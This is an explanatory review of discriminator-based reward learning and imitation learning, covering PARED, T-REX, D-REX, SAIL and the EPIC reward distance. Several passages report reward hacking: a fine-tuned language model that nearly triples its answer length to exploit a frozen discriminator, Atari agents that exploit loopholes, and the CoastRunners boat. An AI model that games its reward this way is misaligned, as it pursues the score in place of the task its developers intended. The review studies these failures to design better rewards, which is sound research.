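*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* provides the clearest comparison of frozen and refitted discriminators. In it, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal introduced the PARED method. They wanted a language model to answer the same prompt differently for adults and for children. Despite the title, another model, GPT-5.1, wrote the 4,000 main demonstrations, with instructions for each audience.

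PARED describes each response with eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from a third language model, the proportions of five automatically identified topics, and the length in tokens. The discriminator is a logistic regression on 44 terms, which are these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. Each audience has its own discriminator, and the reward is log D. After a short warm-up, PARED refits the discriminator on every new batch of responses. Each refit gives half the weight to the original data and half to responses from the last 30 steps, along with matching demonstrations. In the frozen version, the discriminator never changes after the first fit.

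The most revealing runs started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, after *supervised fine-tuning* on the demonstrations, which is behavioural cloning for language models. These are the results for the two versions:

| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Final AUC on held-out prompts | 0.076 | 0.54 |

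With the frozen discriminator, the model's answers grew to almost three times the length of the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens. The AUC of 0.076 means the discriminator almost always scored the model's answers above the expert's.

The researchers could find the cause because the features have names. The frozen discriminator for adults had a coefficient of +2.57 on length (in units of 2,048 tokens) and +2.75 on its square. Increasing the length from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the logit by about 2.4 through these two terms alone, which multiplies the odds of "expert" by about ten. Terms that combine length with other features change the total, but longer answers evidently received higher rewards.

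Answers didn't grow longer this way in the runs that started from the original model, before fine-tuning. A plausible explanation is that the fine-tuned model already resembled the expert on these features. The first discriminator's AUC was only 0.52 in the runs that started from the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.83 in those that started from the original, so its reward was based on small differences that might not hold for much longer answers.

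PARED also penalises changes from the starting model, with a weight of only β = 0.01. The policy that maximises this objective would multiply each response's original probability by D¹⁰⁰. A response with D = 0.9 would gain a factor of about 10²⁵ over one with D = 0.5. Training stops long before the policy reaches this optimum, but such a weak penalty could do little to keep the answers short.

### What refitting did for the quality of the answers

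To measure quality, the researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare each answer with one from the original Qwen model. It judged every pair in both orders, and pairs with inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table shows the percentage of wins, leaving out ties:

| Starting model | Features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All eight | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuned | All eight | 58.1 | 85.8 |
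| Original | Without length | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuned | Without length | 83.7 | 84.6 |

Fine-tuning alone won 79.0 percent of the time, so further training on the frozen reward made the fine-tuned model much worse, while refitting made it better. In a direct comparison, the refitted version won 84.2 percent of the time. The same comparison was inconclusive for the runs that started from the original model.

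Refitting made little difference without the length feature, so removing a feature that the model can exploit may work as well as refitting. But the designer has to know which feature to remove, whereas refitting corrected the problem without that knowledge.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar failure with a discriminator that compares a small model's responses with those of a larger one. When the researchers froze the discriminator after a warm-up phase, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training.

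A frozen discriminator is safer when it only chooses among existing answers. Wiliński and colleagues used one to pick the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the model GPT-OSS-20B, and the chosen answer beat a random one 58.2 percent of the time. The benefit was modest, but the answers came from an unchanged model, so none had been optimised to exploit the score.

The scores in this experiment also call for caution, because they probably depended partly on which model had written an answer, not only on how well it suited the audience. The discriminators separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's answers with an AUC of 0.875, but the AUC was only 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the audience instructions and one without.

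### Learned weights against equal weights

A simpler reward would take the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no demonstrations or discriminator. The researchers tested this hand-weighted reward on Qwen and on Gemma 3-4B, another small open model. These are the win rates against each original model, in percent:

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0 | 50.1 |
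| Hand-weighted reward only | 72.4 | 68.4 |
| PARED only | 72.1 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then hand-weighted reward | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8 | 61.8 |

On Qwen, PARED clearly won after fine-tuning, and the hand-weighted reward made the fine-tuned model worse. Wiliński and colleagues see this as evidence for using the demonstrations to learn how to combine the features. On Gemma, however, the hand-weighted reward won by a wide margin with or without fine-tuning. One possible reason is that Gemma had less to learn from the demonstrations, since fine-tuning on them didn't improve its win rate. Once a model matches the demonstrations, it can still increase a reward for high scores but not a reward for resembling them.

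All of these results depend on a single judge model, whose scores may be biased toward certain styles or lengths. The reported uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs. The gap between frozen and refitted rewards on fine-tuned Qwen is large enough to be convincing, but the smaller differences are less certain.

### What refitting costs

If the discriminator relies on a superficial feature, refitting it can keep changing the behavior it rewards. *Right in the Right Way* describes training a language model to write stories. When the discriminator received the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier, and the stories earned a higher reward for quality, when the discriminator instead received short descriptions of plot, style and tone. According to the paper, careful engineering reduced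 but did not eliminate the instability.

In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) examined this instability in AMP, an adversarial method for teaching simulated humanoids to move like motion recordings. They stopped updating the policy but continued to train the discriminator. The unchanged policy's rewards still varied greatly from one attempt to the next, though less for policies that had trained longer.

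In another test, the discriminator was retrained against a paused policy. It reached perfect accuracy within 75 updates, even when the policy had already trained on five million samples, and its scores for the policy's movements quickly dropped to zero. A powerful discriminator can therefore learn to tell the agent from the expert so well that its reward becomes useless long before the agent matches the expert.

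A discriminator that learns too slowly also causes problems. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single discriminator update per policy update can leave the reward noisy and open to exploitation. The paper's remedies are several discriminator updates per policy update, stored examples from earlier rounds, and a limit on the size of each reward.

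In the robot simulations of Orsini and colleagues, by contrast, discriminators without regularisation worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The researchers suspect that such slow learning acts as regularisation. They also got the best results by storing as much of the agent's past behaviour as possible for training the discriminator. How fast the discriminator should learn evidently depends on how easily it can overfit and how fast the agent changes.

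Keeping old behaviour in the comparison is a common way to steady the reward. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the choice of agent data as a design question, since the reward depends directly on which of the agent's responses the discriminator trains on. Its method keeps some comparisons in place over time, while the agent still learns from fresh responses. PARED similarly gives half the weight to its original data. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability, perhaps partly because a logistic regression with 44 terms can't memorise its data the way a large network can.

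Diwan and colleagues avoid refitting altogether. Before the agent starts to learn, their method, NEAR, adds different amounts of noise to the expert's movements and trains a network to estimate how close any movement is to the expert's data. This training uses none of the agent's behaviour. As the agent improves, NEAR switches to versions of the reward with less noise.

NEAR's movements were often smoother than AMP's, but AMP followed the expert's poses more closely on four of six tasks, and the two were about equal on walking. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands why adversarial methods work so well despite their problems. A fixed reward also doesn't prevent overshooting. If the reward were just the log of the expert's occupancy, the agent in the three-pair example would still do only A.

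### Differences that refitting cannot correct

Refitting can correct only the differences that the discriminator can detect. PARED's discriminator does no better than chance whenever the expert and agent have the same averages for every feature, every squared feature and every product of two features. Suppose the expert's answers are 300 or 700 tokens long, equally often. The agent writes 500 tokens three quarters of the time, and otherwise 100 or 900, equally often. Both average 500 tokens with the same variance, so the discriminator can't distinguish them by length, even though they never write answers of the same length.

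Something like this may have happened in the refitted run on fine-tuned Qwen. The AUC stayed near 0.5, but *maximum mean discrepancy*, a more sensitive measure of the distance between the two sets of features, tripled from 0.0075 to 0.0236 while the judged quality of the answers rose. The improvement therefore didn't come from a closer overall match to the demonstrations, and an AUC near 0.5 isn't proof that the agent has matched the expert.

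The discriminator can't detect differences that the eight features don't capture. If the model that scores helpfulness misses a false statement, an answer containing it can get the same eight feature values as a correct one, and refitting the discriminator won't separate them.

Giving the discriminator more information doesn't guarantee it will learn the right distinction. *Right in the Right Way* also trained a model to repair faulty programs, using the discriminator's score as the only reward. The discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the proposed repair. The demonstrations were all repairs written by people. The model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its repairs were no more likely to work.

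## What can demonstrations not tell the agent, however good the discriminator?

Even an ideal discriminator, trained on unlimited data and refit after every policy update, would give a reward that depends only on how often the expert and the agent each do something. The reward would not reflect how much the action matters or why the expert chose it.

### A rare emergency and an everyday habit

Suppose an agent learns to drive from an expert, and emergencies fill 0.1 percent of all steps. In an emergency, the expert accelerates 1 percent of the time and otherwise brakes, while the agent always accelerates. On every other step the road is empty, and the driver picks one of two equally good lanes. The expert picks the left lane 90 percent of the time and the agent picks it half the time. If both meet emergencies equally often, KL(agent‖expert) has two parts:

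- emergencies: 0.001 × log(1/0.01) ≈ 0.005
- lanes: 0.999 × [0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1)] ≈ 0.51

The harmless difference in lane habit contributes about a hundred times as much to the divergence as the deadly difference in emergencies. An agent that corrected only its lane habit would remove 99 percent of the divergence and still accelerate in every emergency. This is consistent with the earlier bound on lost return, because that bound grows with the largest possible reward or penalty.

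If training stops short of a perfect match, rare errors are likely to survive, even though the discriminator's reward in the emergency itself is strong. Accelerating earns log(0.01/1) = −4.6, and braking, which the agent never does, would earn an unlimited reward. An agent that could set its behaviour separately in each situation, and that sometimes tried braking, would soon learn to do it. But real policies share weights across situations, and 999 of every 1,000 steps in the policy gradient concern lanes.

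Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL* (Risk-Averse Imitation Learning), found signs of this on five simulated control tasks. They measured each run's cost by the task's true reward, and on most of the tasks GAIL agents had more very costly runs than their experts did. Their method therefore adds a penalty for *conditional value at risk*, here the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. They report that this lowered the tail risk.

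However, RAIL can identify the worst runs only by the discriminator's cost. This works if disasters look very unlike the expert's behavior, as a fall probably does in a running task. It would work badly for the driving agent. Over 100 steps, the agent's random lane choices alone give the total log-ratio reward a standard deviation of about 11, while accelerating in an emergency contributes only −4.6. The runs RAIL picked out as worst would therefore mostly be those with many unusual lane choices.

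*Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) sets a stricter goal, that the agent's tail risk should be no worse than the expert's, and argues that ordinary imitation can't meet it. This objection applies only to imperfect imitation, because an agent that matched the expert's behaviour perfectly would have bad runs exactly as often as the expert.

To give rare situations their proper weight, the agent needs information about outcomes. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure how critical each demonstrated state is. They freeze a cloned policy and train an adversary that may alter its actions slightly and earns more when the task fails. A state's score is the increase in expected failure from the worst small change to the expert's action:

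C(s) = max over δ of Q(s, a_E + δ) − Q(s, a_E)

where a_E is the expert's action, δ is the change, and a higher Q means that failure is more likely. When a robot had to pick up a hammer, the score peaked just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. Nothing dramatic happens at that moment, but a small error there makes the hammer fall. Simpler measures, such as the distance to the hammer, missed this.

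Ciftci and colleagues used the scores to give critical states more weight in behavioural cloning, which improved the policies. The same weights could in principle go into a discriminator's training. But the adversary needs practice runs and a signal for whether each run succeeded, and the demonstrations provide neither.

A designer can also use a reward to tell the agent directly what to avoid. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the data covered thoroughly, but adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures by over 38 percent in the most difficult ones. Even that much data evidently didn't make up for the lack of an explicit reward.

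### Paying the agent to make the expert's mistakes

Suppose an expert drops the block in 20 percent of its lifts and the agent, after some training, drops it in only 5 percent. The log-ratio reward is then log(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 for a drop and log(0.80/0.95) = −0.17 for a clean lift. A discriminator that works correctly therefore rewards the agent for dropping more blocks.

Imitation is not generally meant to outperform the expert, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis put it, but it sometimes does. If a demonstrator's mistakes are random, an agent that always takes the most common action in each state avoids most of them. Inverse reinforcement learning can also treat occasional mistakes as noise around a better intention. But Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) point out in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that this helps only when the demonstrations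 are slightly flawed, and that it generally can't produce a much better policy than the demonstrator's.

### Learning from a ranking

If somebody can say which demonstrations are better, the agent can learn in which direction improvement lies. This is the idea of T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It trains a network r(s) so that better demonstrations have higher total reward. For a pair of demonstrations i and j, the network's probability that j is better is

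P(j better than i) = exp R_j / (exp R_i + exp R_j)

where R is the sum of r(s) over the demonstration. If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88. So T-REX also trains a classifier, but its logit is the difference in total reward between two demonstrations, instead of a comparison between the expert and the agent. The reward doesn't depend on the agent and stays fixed while a new policy trains on it.

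The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games. Each game had 12 demonstrations from a partly trained agent, and the ranking came from the true game score. They hid the score display from the reward network. These are the resulting scores:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
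| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven Atari games and failed completely in Hero. The comparison with GAIL makes ranking look more valuable than it is, because GAIL struggles on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations. The Q*bert result is also less impressive than it looks, because the learned reward predicted the true score poorly and the agent had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appears in no demonstration.

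The extra information can contain some errors. On Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 percent of the pairwise comparisons. When paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, their rankings agreed with the true scores on only 63 to 88 percent of pairs, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On simulated running tasks, knowing the order in which a learner produced the demonstrations was usually enough, assuming that later ones were better.

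### Making a ranking out of noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) doesn't need a human ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, clone the demonstrator and then make the clone act at random some fraction of the time. They assume that more noise means worse performance, rank the resulting recordings by noise level, and give the ranking to T-REX. A feature equally common at every noise level gets no credit, so a lamp that is always on shouldn't affect the reward.

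D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. Its score was 77 percent higher on Hopper and 418 percent higher on HalfCheetah, where the demonstration was very poor. On Q*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. To check that the learned reward was more than a survival bonus, the researchers trained other agents on a constant reward of +1 per step, and D-REX did better on every game except Pong. On Hopper, GAIL scored 2,700 points, more than both D-REX (2,072) and the best demonstration (1,168). Survival bias may have helped GAIL, since matching the demonstrator can't explain a higher score than the demonstrator's.

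Brown and colleagues also proved when an agent is certain to beat its demonstrator. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, it is enough that

best possible return − demonstrator's return > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

where ε is the largest error in the learned reward and ε_Φ measures how far the agent's feature totals are from those of the best policy. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.05, the last term is 1, so the demonstrator must fall short of the best possible return by more than 1. A poor demonstrator leaves room for improvement, while a nearly perfect one leaves little.

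Adding noise can help D-REX learn that random slips are bad, but it is less reliable for consistent faults. If a demonstrator always takes a needless detour, the cloned policy takes it too, and noise disrupts the detour along with everything useful. D-REX may then learn a reward that favors the detour. A human ranking would correct this only if some demonstrations avoided the detour.

Chen and colleagues criticise D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. Given three recordings ranked by noise, its training objective puts the middle recording's total reward exactly halfway between the other two, whether that recording has 50 percent noise or 1 percent. In their tests on ten tasks, performance fell along an S-shaped curve as noise increased, and the curve differed from task to task.

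Their own method, SSRR, first runs AIRL, then uses AIRL's reward to score the policy at different noise levels, fits an S-curve to the scores, and trains a new reward to follow the curve. Because AIRL's reward may be unreliable for behaviour that differs from its latest policy's, they also add noise to that policy during AIRL's training. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, SSRR's reward had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true reward, and its policies beat the demonstrations by 141 to 192 percent, compared with 39 to 89 percent for D-REX. A real robot trained with SSRR learned a table tennis stroke that returned the ball 32 percent faster and with 40 percent more topspin than the user's. But SSRR also assumes that noise makes behaviour worse, so it has the same problem with the detour.

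### Several demonstrators of unknown skill

Large data sets often mix good and bad demonstrators without labels, and GAIL treats them all as experts. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, propose LEOS-IL, which uses the differences between demonstrators instead of a ranking. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions. If driver A is good 90 percent of the time and driver B 30 percent, a state-action pair that is common in A's data and rare in B's is probably good.

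The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each pair, then uses the predictions to infer the quality of the pair and the skill of each demonstrator. The data alone don't show which of the two kinds of behaviour is good, so an expert has to judge a few examples. The experiments used five examples, and one worked about as well.

These are the average scores with six demonstrators whose share of good behaviour ranged from 10 to 90 percent:

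| Task | GAIL, all data | GAIL, good data only | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,387 | 5,660 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,036 | 9,278 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 77 | 294 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 949 | 3,703 | 3,959 |

Bad demonstrations clearly ruined GAIL's performance, but LEOS-IL did nearly as well with them as a hand-picked data set would have allowed. It still did well when only 5 to 15 percent of each demonstrator's data was good, though it did worse than GAIL trained on hand-picked data on three of the four tasks.

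The test favoured the method because the data really did come from two policies, one good and one bad, mixed in different proportions, and the researchers set the share of data to trust equal to the true average. Human demonstrators, by contrast, have their own styles and make different mistakes. LEOS-IL aims only to match the good behaviour in the data, whereas T-REX tries to outperform it.

### Where neither expert nor agent has been

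In a state that neither the expert nor the agent has visited, the discriminator's score is extrapolation. Training partly corrects this, because when the agent visits a state that the expert never does, the refitted discriminator lowers that state's score. But the agent has to visit the state first, and it may still reach unvisited states after training.

Visiting such places doesn't reveal which are dangerous, either. Suppose the expert driver never stops in a lay-by and never drives into a ditch, and the agent has done both. The ideal D is 0 for both. In practice the two scores will differ, but only because of how the network happens to generalise.

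One can reply that an imitator doesn't need to tell them apart, since it should stay where the expert's data are. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build this into the reward. Their method, SAIL, first estimates the expert's *support*, meaning the set of state-action pairs that the expert might produce. It takes a network with random, fixed weights and trains a second network to copy its outputs on the expert's pairs. The copy is accurate on similar pairs and poor elsewhere, so exp(−σ × squared error) is near 1 on familiar pairs and near 0 on unfamiliar ones, where σ is a constant. SAIL multiplies this score by the discriminator's output:

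r(s,a) = support score × D(s,a)

An unfamiliar pair with D = 0.9 and a support score of 0.05 gets a reward of only 0.045, while a familiar pair with D = 0.6 and a support score of 0.95 gets 0.57. (Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign for D.)

The table shows average scores over 50 attempts, with standard deviations. In the last column, the task was to land a spacecraft, and the researchers had switched off the rule that ends an episode after a crash:

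| Reward | Ant | Humanoid | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1,013 ± 16 | 8,781 ± 3,113 | 170 ± 81 |
| D | 3,413 ± 745 | 10,133 ± 1,859 | −69 ± 80 |
| Support score × D | 4,176 ± 203 | 10,590 ± 52 | 257 ± 21 |
| Expert | 4,821 | 10,413 | 254 |

On Ant, most of the improvement came from replacing −log(1 − D) with D, which can't exceed 1. The support score most clearly improved consistency. On Humanoid, agents without it occasionally crashed, which hardly affected the average but accounts for the large standard deviations. The simulated results come from the best of five training runs, so they don't show how reliably each method trains. On Lunar Lander, agents still alternated between landing and hovering during training, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAIL only partly removes survival bias.

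Multiplying D by a support score makes sense only because D is never negative. A log-ratio reward can be negative, so if a familiar pair had a reward of −3, an unfamiliar pair whose reward had shrunk to nearly zero would get a higher reward.

The support score also can't show the agent what to do when it can't reach the states the expert visited. In *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026) warn that adversarially trained agents may force the expert's trajectory onto a situation it doesn't suit, especially when there are few demonstrations. They therefore train their agent mainly by other means and use a discriminator only for a short final stage.

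Examples of how an expert responds to unfamiliar states would help. DAgger collects them by asking the expert what to do in states the agent has reached. DART disturbs the expert's actions during the demonstrations so that the recordings include recoveries. Both need more of the expert's time, and neither can cover every situation in advance.

### What the expert never does

Suppose a delivery robot learns from a person who always enters a building by the front door, never the side door. The side door may set off an alarm, it may lead nowhere useful, or it may have been locked that week. The demonstrations are the same in all three cases. Under AIRL's ideal f, which equals log π_E(a|s), an action the expert never takes gets a reward of minus infinity, whatever the reason.

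A robot that copies the person and uses the front door doesn't need to know why the person didn't use the side door. The reason matters when the robot can't copy, for example because the front door is blocked. The robot should then try the side door if it was merely locked before, but wait if it has an alarm. Besides the ambiguity between rewards discussed earlier, the learner may be wrong about which actions the expert could have taken. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic for reward learning.

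Examples of what not to do can fill part of this gap. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns from trajectories labelled as undesirable. It estimates how likely each state-action pair is to be risky and gives riskier behaviour less weight in behavioural cloning. This could teach the robot about the alarm, but only if some recording shows a robot setting it off. A written rule or a simulated violation is a better source for prohibitions that should not be broken even once. To learn that a door was merely locked, the robot would need a record of which options were available to the expert.

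### When the expert sees more than the agent

Suppose a human driver stops at a green light only after hearing a siren, which happens at 5 percent of green lights. The agent has a camera but no microphone. If the discriminator also receives only the camera images, the agent can match the expert perfectly by stopping at a random 5 percent of green lights. D is then 0.5 everywhere, but the agent fails to stop for 95 percent of the sirens. The guarantee that a perfect match earns the expert's return doesn't apply, because the true reward depends on something missing from the state.

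Giving the discriminator a microphone lets it detect the problem but doesn't solve it, because the agent still can't hear the siren. The agent must act the same way whether or not there is a siren, so it will sometimes stop or drive on when the expert never would. KL(agent‖expert) is therefore infinite for every policy available to the agent. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* aims to leave out demonstrations that the robot's body can't reproduce. That doesn't help here, because the agent is physically able to stop but can't tell when it should.

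The hidden information may leave visible traces. Other drivers pull over when they hear a siren, so an agent that remembers the last few seconds of video could often work out that an emergency vehicle is approaching. Where there are no such traces, the agent needs the missing sensor, or the expert can give the demonstrations while watching only the agent's camera. The agent can match those demonstrations. A careful driver who can't hear would probably slow down at every crossing, and the agent should do the same.

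## How do these rewards compare with hand-specified ones?

If a designer hand-specifies a reward that penalises collisions with ambulances, an agent that can't hear the siren will learn by trial and error to slow down at crossings, even if no driver in the recordings does so. But the designer has to think of ambulances, and the simulator has to contain them. A discriminator reward doesn't require this foresight, but the agent can learn from it only what the drivers did.

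### Point by point

| | Hand-specified reward | Discriminator reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A designer who can define success, and a way to measure it | Demonstrations and the agent's own practice data |
| During training | Stays fixed | Changes whenever the discriminator is refitted |
| Density | Sparse if it pays only for success, dense if the designer adds shaping | A reward at every step |
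| Situations outside the data | The formula applies wherever its inputs can be measured | Depends on how the network generalises |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the formula | Needs probing, unless it uses a few named features |
| Typical failure | A high score for unintended behaviour | Rewards for irrelevant differences or the expert's mistakes |

A hand-specified reward can be harder to measure than to define. A reward of +1 for each step with the block in the air takes one line of code in a simulator, which stores the block's height. On a real table, someone has to install a camera and write software to track the block. A discriminator can use the robot's ordinary sensor readings if the demonstrations contain the same kind of readings.

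With a fixed reward, a rising score means the agent is getting better at whatever the formula measures. But a discriminator's rewards can fall while the agent improves if the discriminator improves faster.

A dense reward can make learning much easier. TRAIL's robot learned to stack blocks from a discriminator reward, while an agent with the same demonstrations and a sparse reward of one point per solved step did not. A designer can also write a dense reward by hand, but risks the kind of mistake that made the CoastRunners boat go in circles.

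That boat also shows that a designer can read a reward formula without foreseeing the behavior it will produce. But a well-chosen formula has an advantage over a learned reward when conditions change. For example, the ant with two disabled legs did more than twice as well when retrained on the true reward as when retrained on the reward AIRL had learned.

An agent can raise its score on a hand-specified reward far beyond what the designer imagined, whereas a discriminator that keeps training pulls the agent back towards the expert's behaviour, even if the agent has found a better way to do the task. Neither kind of reward is always better. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, the learned reward did better than a hand-weighted one on one fine-tuned language model and worse on another.

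### Judging a learned reward by a hidden one

In most benchmarks in this field, researchers score the imitator with a hand-specified reward that it never receives during training. They typically train an expert on that reward, record its behaviour, and train the imitator on the recordings. This scoring makes methods easy to compare and exposes agents that get high scores from their discriminators while doing the task badly.

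However, such a benchmark includes only tasks for which somebody has already written a reward that works. It provides little evidence about tasks for which nobody can write a reward, and those tasks are the main reason to learn one. A high score also doesn't prove that the agent learned from the demonstrations, as the Hopper agent with a constant reward showed. And researchers often use the hidden reward to choose settings. Orsini and colleagues reported roughly the best score from 13 random combinations of settings, which a user could expect to match only if they could tell which of the 13 agents is best.

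The hidden measure is itself a designer's choice. Zhu and Wang counted success in two ways when their robot put objects on a plate:

| | Success at some point | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2% | 20.3% |
| Discriminator reward | 76.6% | 58.6% |
| Rival with access to the expert's action probabilities | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Expert | 93.8% | 77.3% |

The competing approach leads by 5.0 points on one measure and by only 0.8 on the other. In one episode, the robot put the object on the plate, then grasped it again and took it off. The discriminator had no direct information about where the object was.

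Without a hidden reward, the discriminator's accuracy may be a poor substitute for measuring progress. In Zhu and Wang's early runs, accuracy dropped sharply while the success rate barely changed. A temporary rise in success is also weak evidence that the learned reward works, because success during practice still peaked at 42 percent when they replaced the reward with random noise.

Zhu and Wang also tried adding the simulator's task reward to the discriminator's, with a weight of 0.05. Success at some point was 69.5 percent, barely above the 68.8 percent at the start of that run. Making four passes over each batch of practice data instead of one raised it to 76.6 percent. They didn't evaluate an unchanged run at the same step, but the policy's optimisation evidently limited performance at least as much as the reward did.

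A stricter test is to train a new agent on the finished reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that this test can mislead in both directions. A good reward looks bad if reinforcement learning fails to optimise it, and a bad reward can look good. For example, if the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C second, the agent still goes to A. The error appears only when A is out of reach and the agent chooses C, the worst option.

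### Comparing two rewards without training an agent

Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance between reward functions, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It takes three steps:

1. Choose a *coverage distribution*, meaning the transitions (s,a,s′) on which to compare the rewards.
2. Convert each reward R into a form that potential-based shaping can't change:

C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

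3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The average E is over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R leaves C unchanged, because the averages contribute the same terms with opposite signs. The correlation does not depend on the scale of the rewards or any added constant. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. EPIC is a pseudometric, so rewards with different numerical values can have distance zero, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

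This example uses the corridor from the discussion of AIRL, with a true reward of 1 at the goal, −1 in the ditch and 0 in the middle, and γ = 0.9. The table compares this reward with three others under two coverage distributions. One gives equal weight to all 18 combinations of state, button and next state, and the other gives equal weight to only the six that can occur in the corridor.

| Reward | Distance, all 18 | Distance, possible six |
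|---|---|---|
| True reward plus shaping based on the state reached | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 for "left" and −0.9 for "right" in the middle | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.9 in the middle, 0 at the goal, −2 in the ditch | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The reward for pressing buttons sent the robot into the ditch after somebody swapped the controls. EPIC detects this problem only if the coverage distribution includes transitions such as pressing "left" and landing in the ditch.

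The reward in the last row fits the corridor's demonstrations but would mislead a robot that can stand still. EPIC compares rewards as if they might have to work under any dynamics, so a learned reward can fit all the data perfectly and still be a large EPIC distance from the true one.

A small distance does come with a guarantee. An agent that optimises reward B instead of reward A loses at most

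16K × ‖R_A‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

of its return under A, where ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of the reward and K is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the optimal agents often make. With all 18 combinations equally likely, K is 18 in the corridor, so the distance would have to be well below 0.01 for the bound to tell us anything. A large distance doesn't imply a large loss. If the environment moved the robot to a random state whatever it did, every policy would earn the same return.

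### What EPIC found in learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC to the maze in which Fu and colleagues had moved a wall. They compared AIRL with two methods that don't use demonstrations. One fits a network directly to values of the true reward, and the other learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The scores are returns under the true reward, so higher is better:

| Reward | EPIC distance | Agent trained alongside it | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
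|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL would have passed an ordinary imitation benchmark here, because the agents trained alongside its rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But new agents trained on those rewards failed, even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions the original agents made, but not for those of an agent just starting to learn. Sapora and colleagues later found the same weakness in rewards from a GAIL-style method.

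This result contrasts with Fu and colleagues' own test, in which new agents could use state-only AIRL's reward to reach the target. The comparison with the other two methods is also uneven, because those methods were trained on data that came directly from the true reward, while AIRL had only demonstrations.

To find EPIC's limits, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage failed completely. Yet EPIC's distance between the two rewards was only 0.017 when the coverage came from random movement, which rarely reaches that spot, and almost zero when it came from an expert. A mixture of expert and random behaviour reached the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.40.

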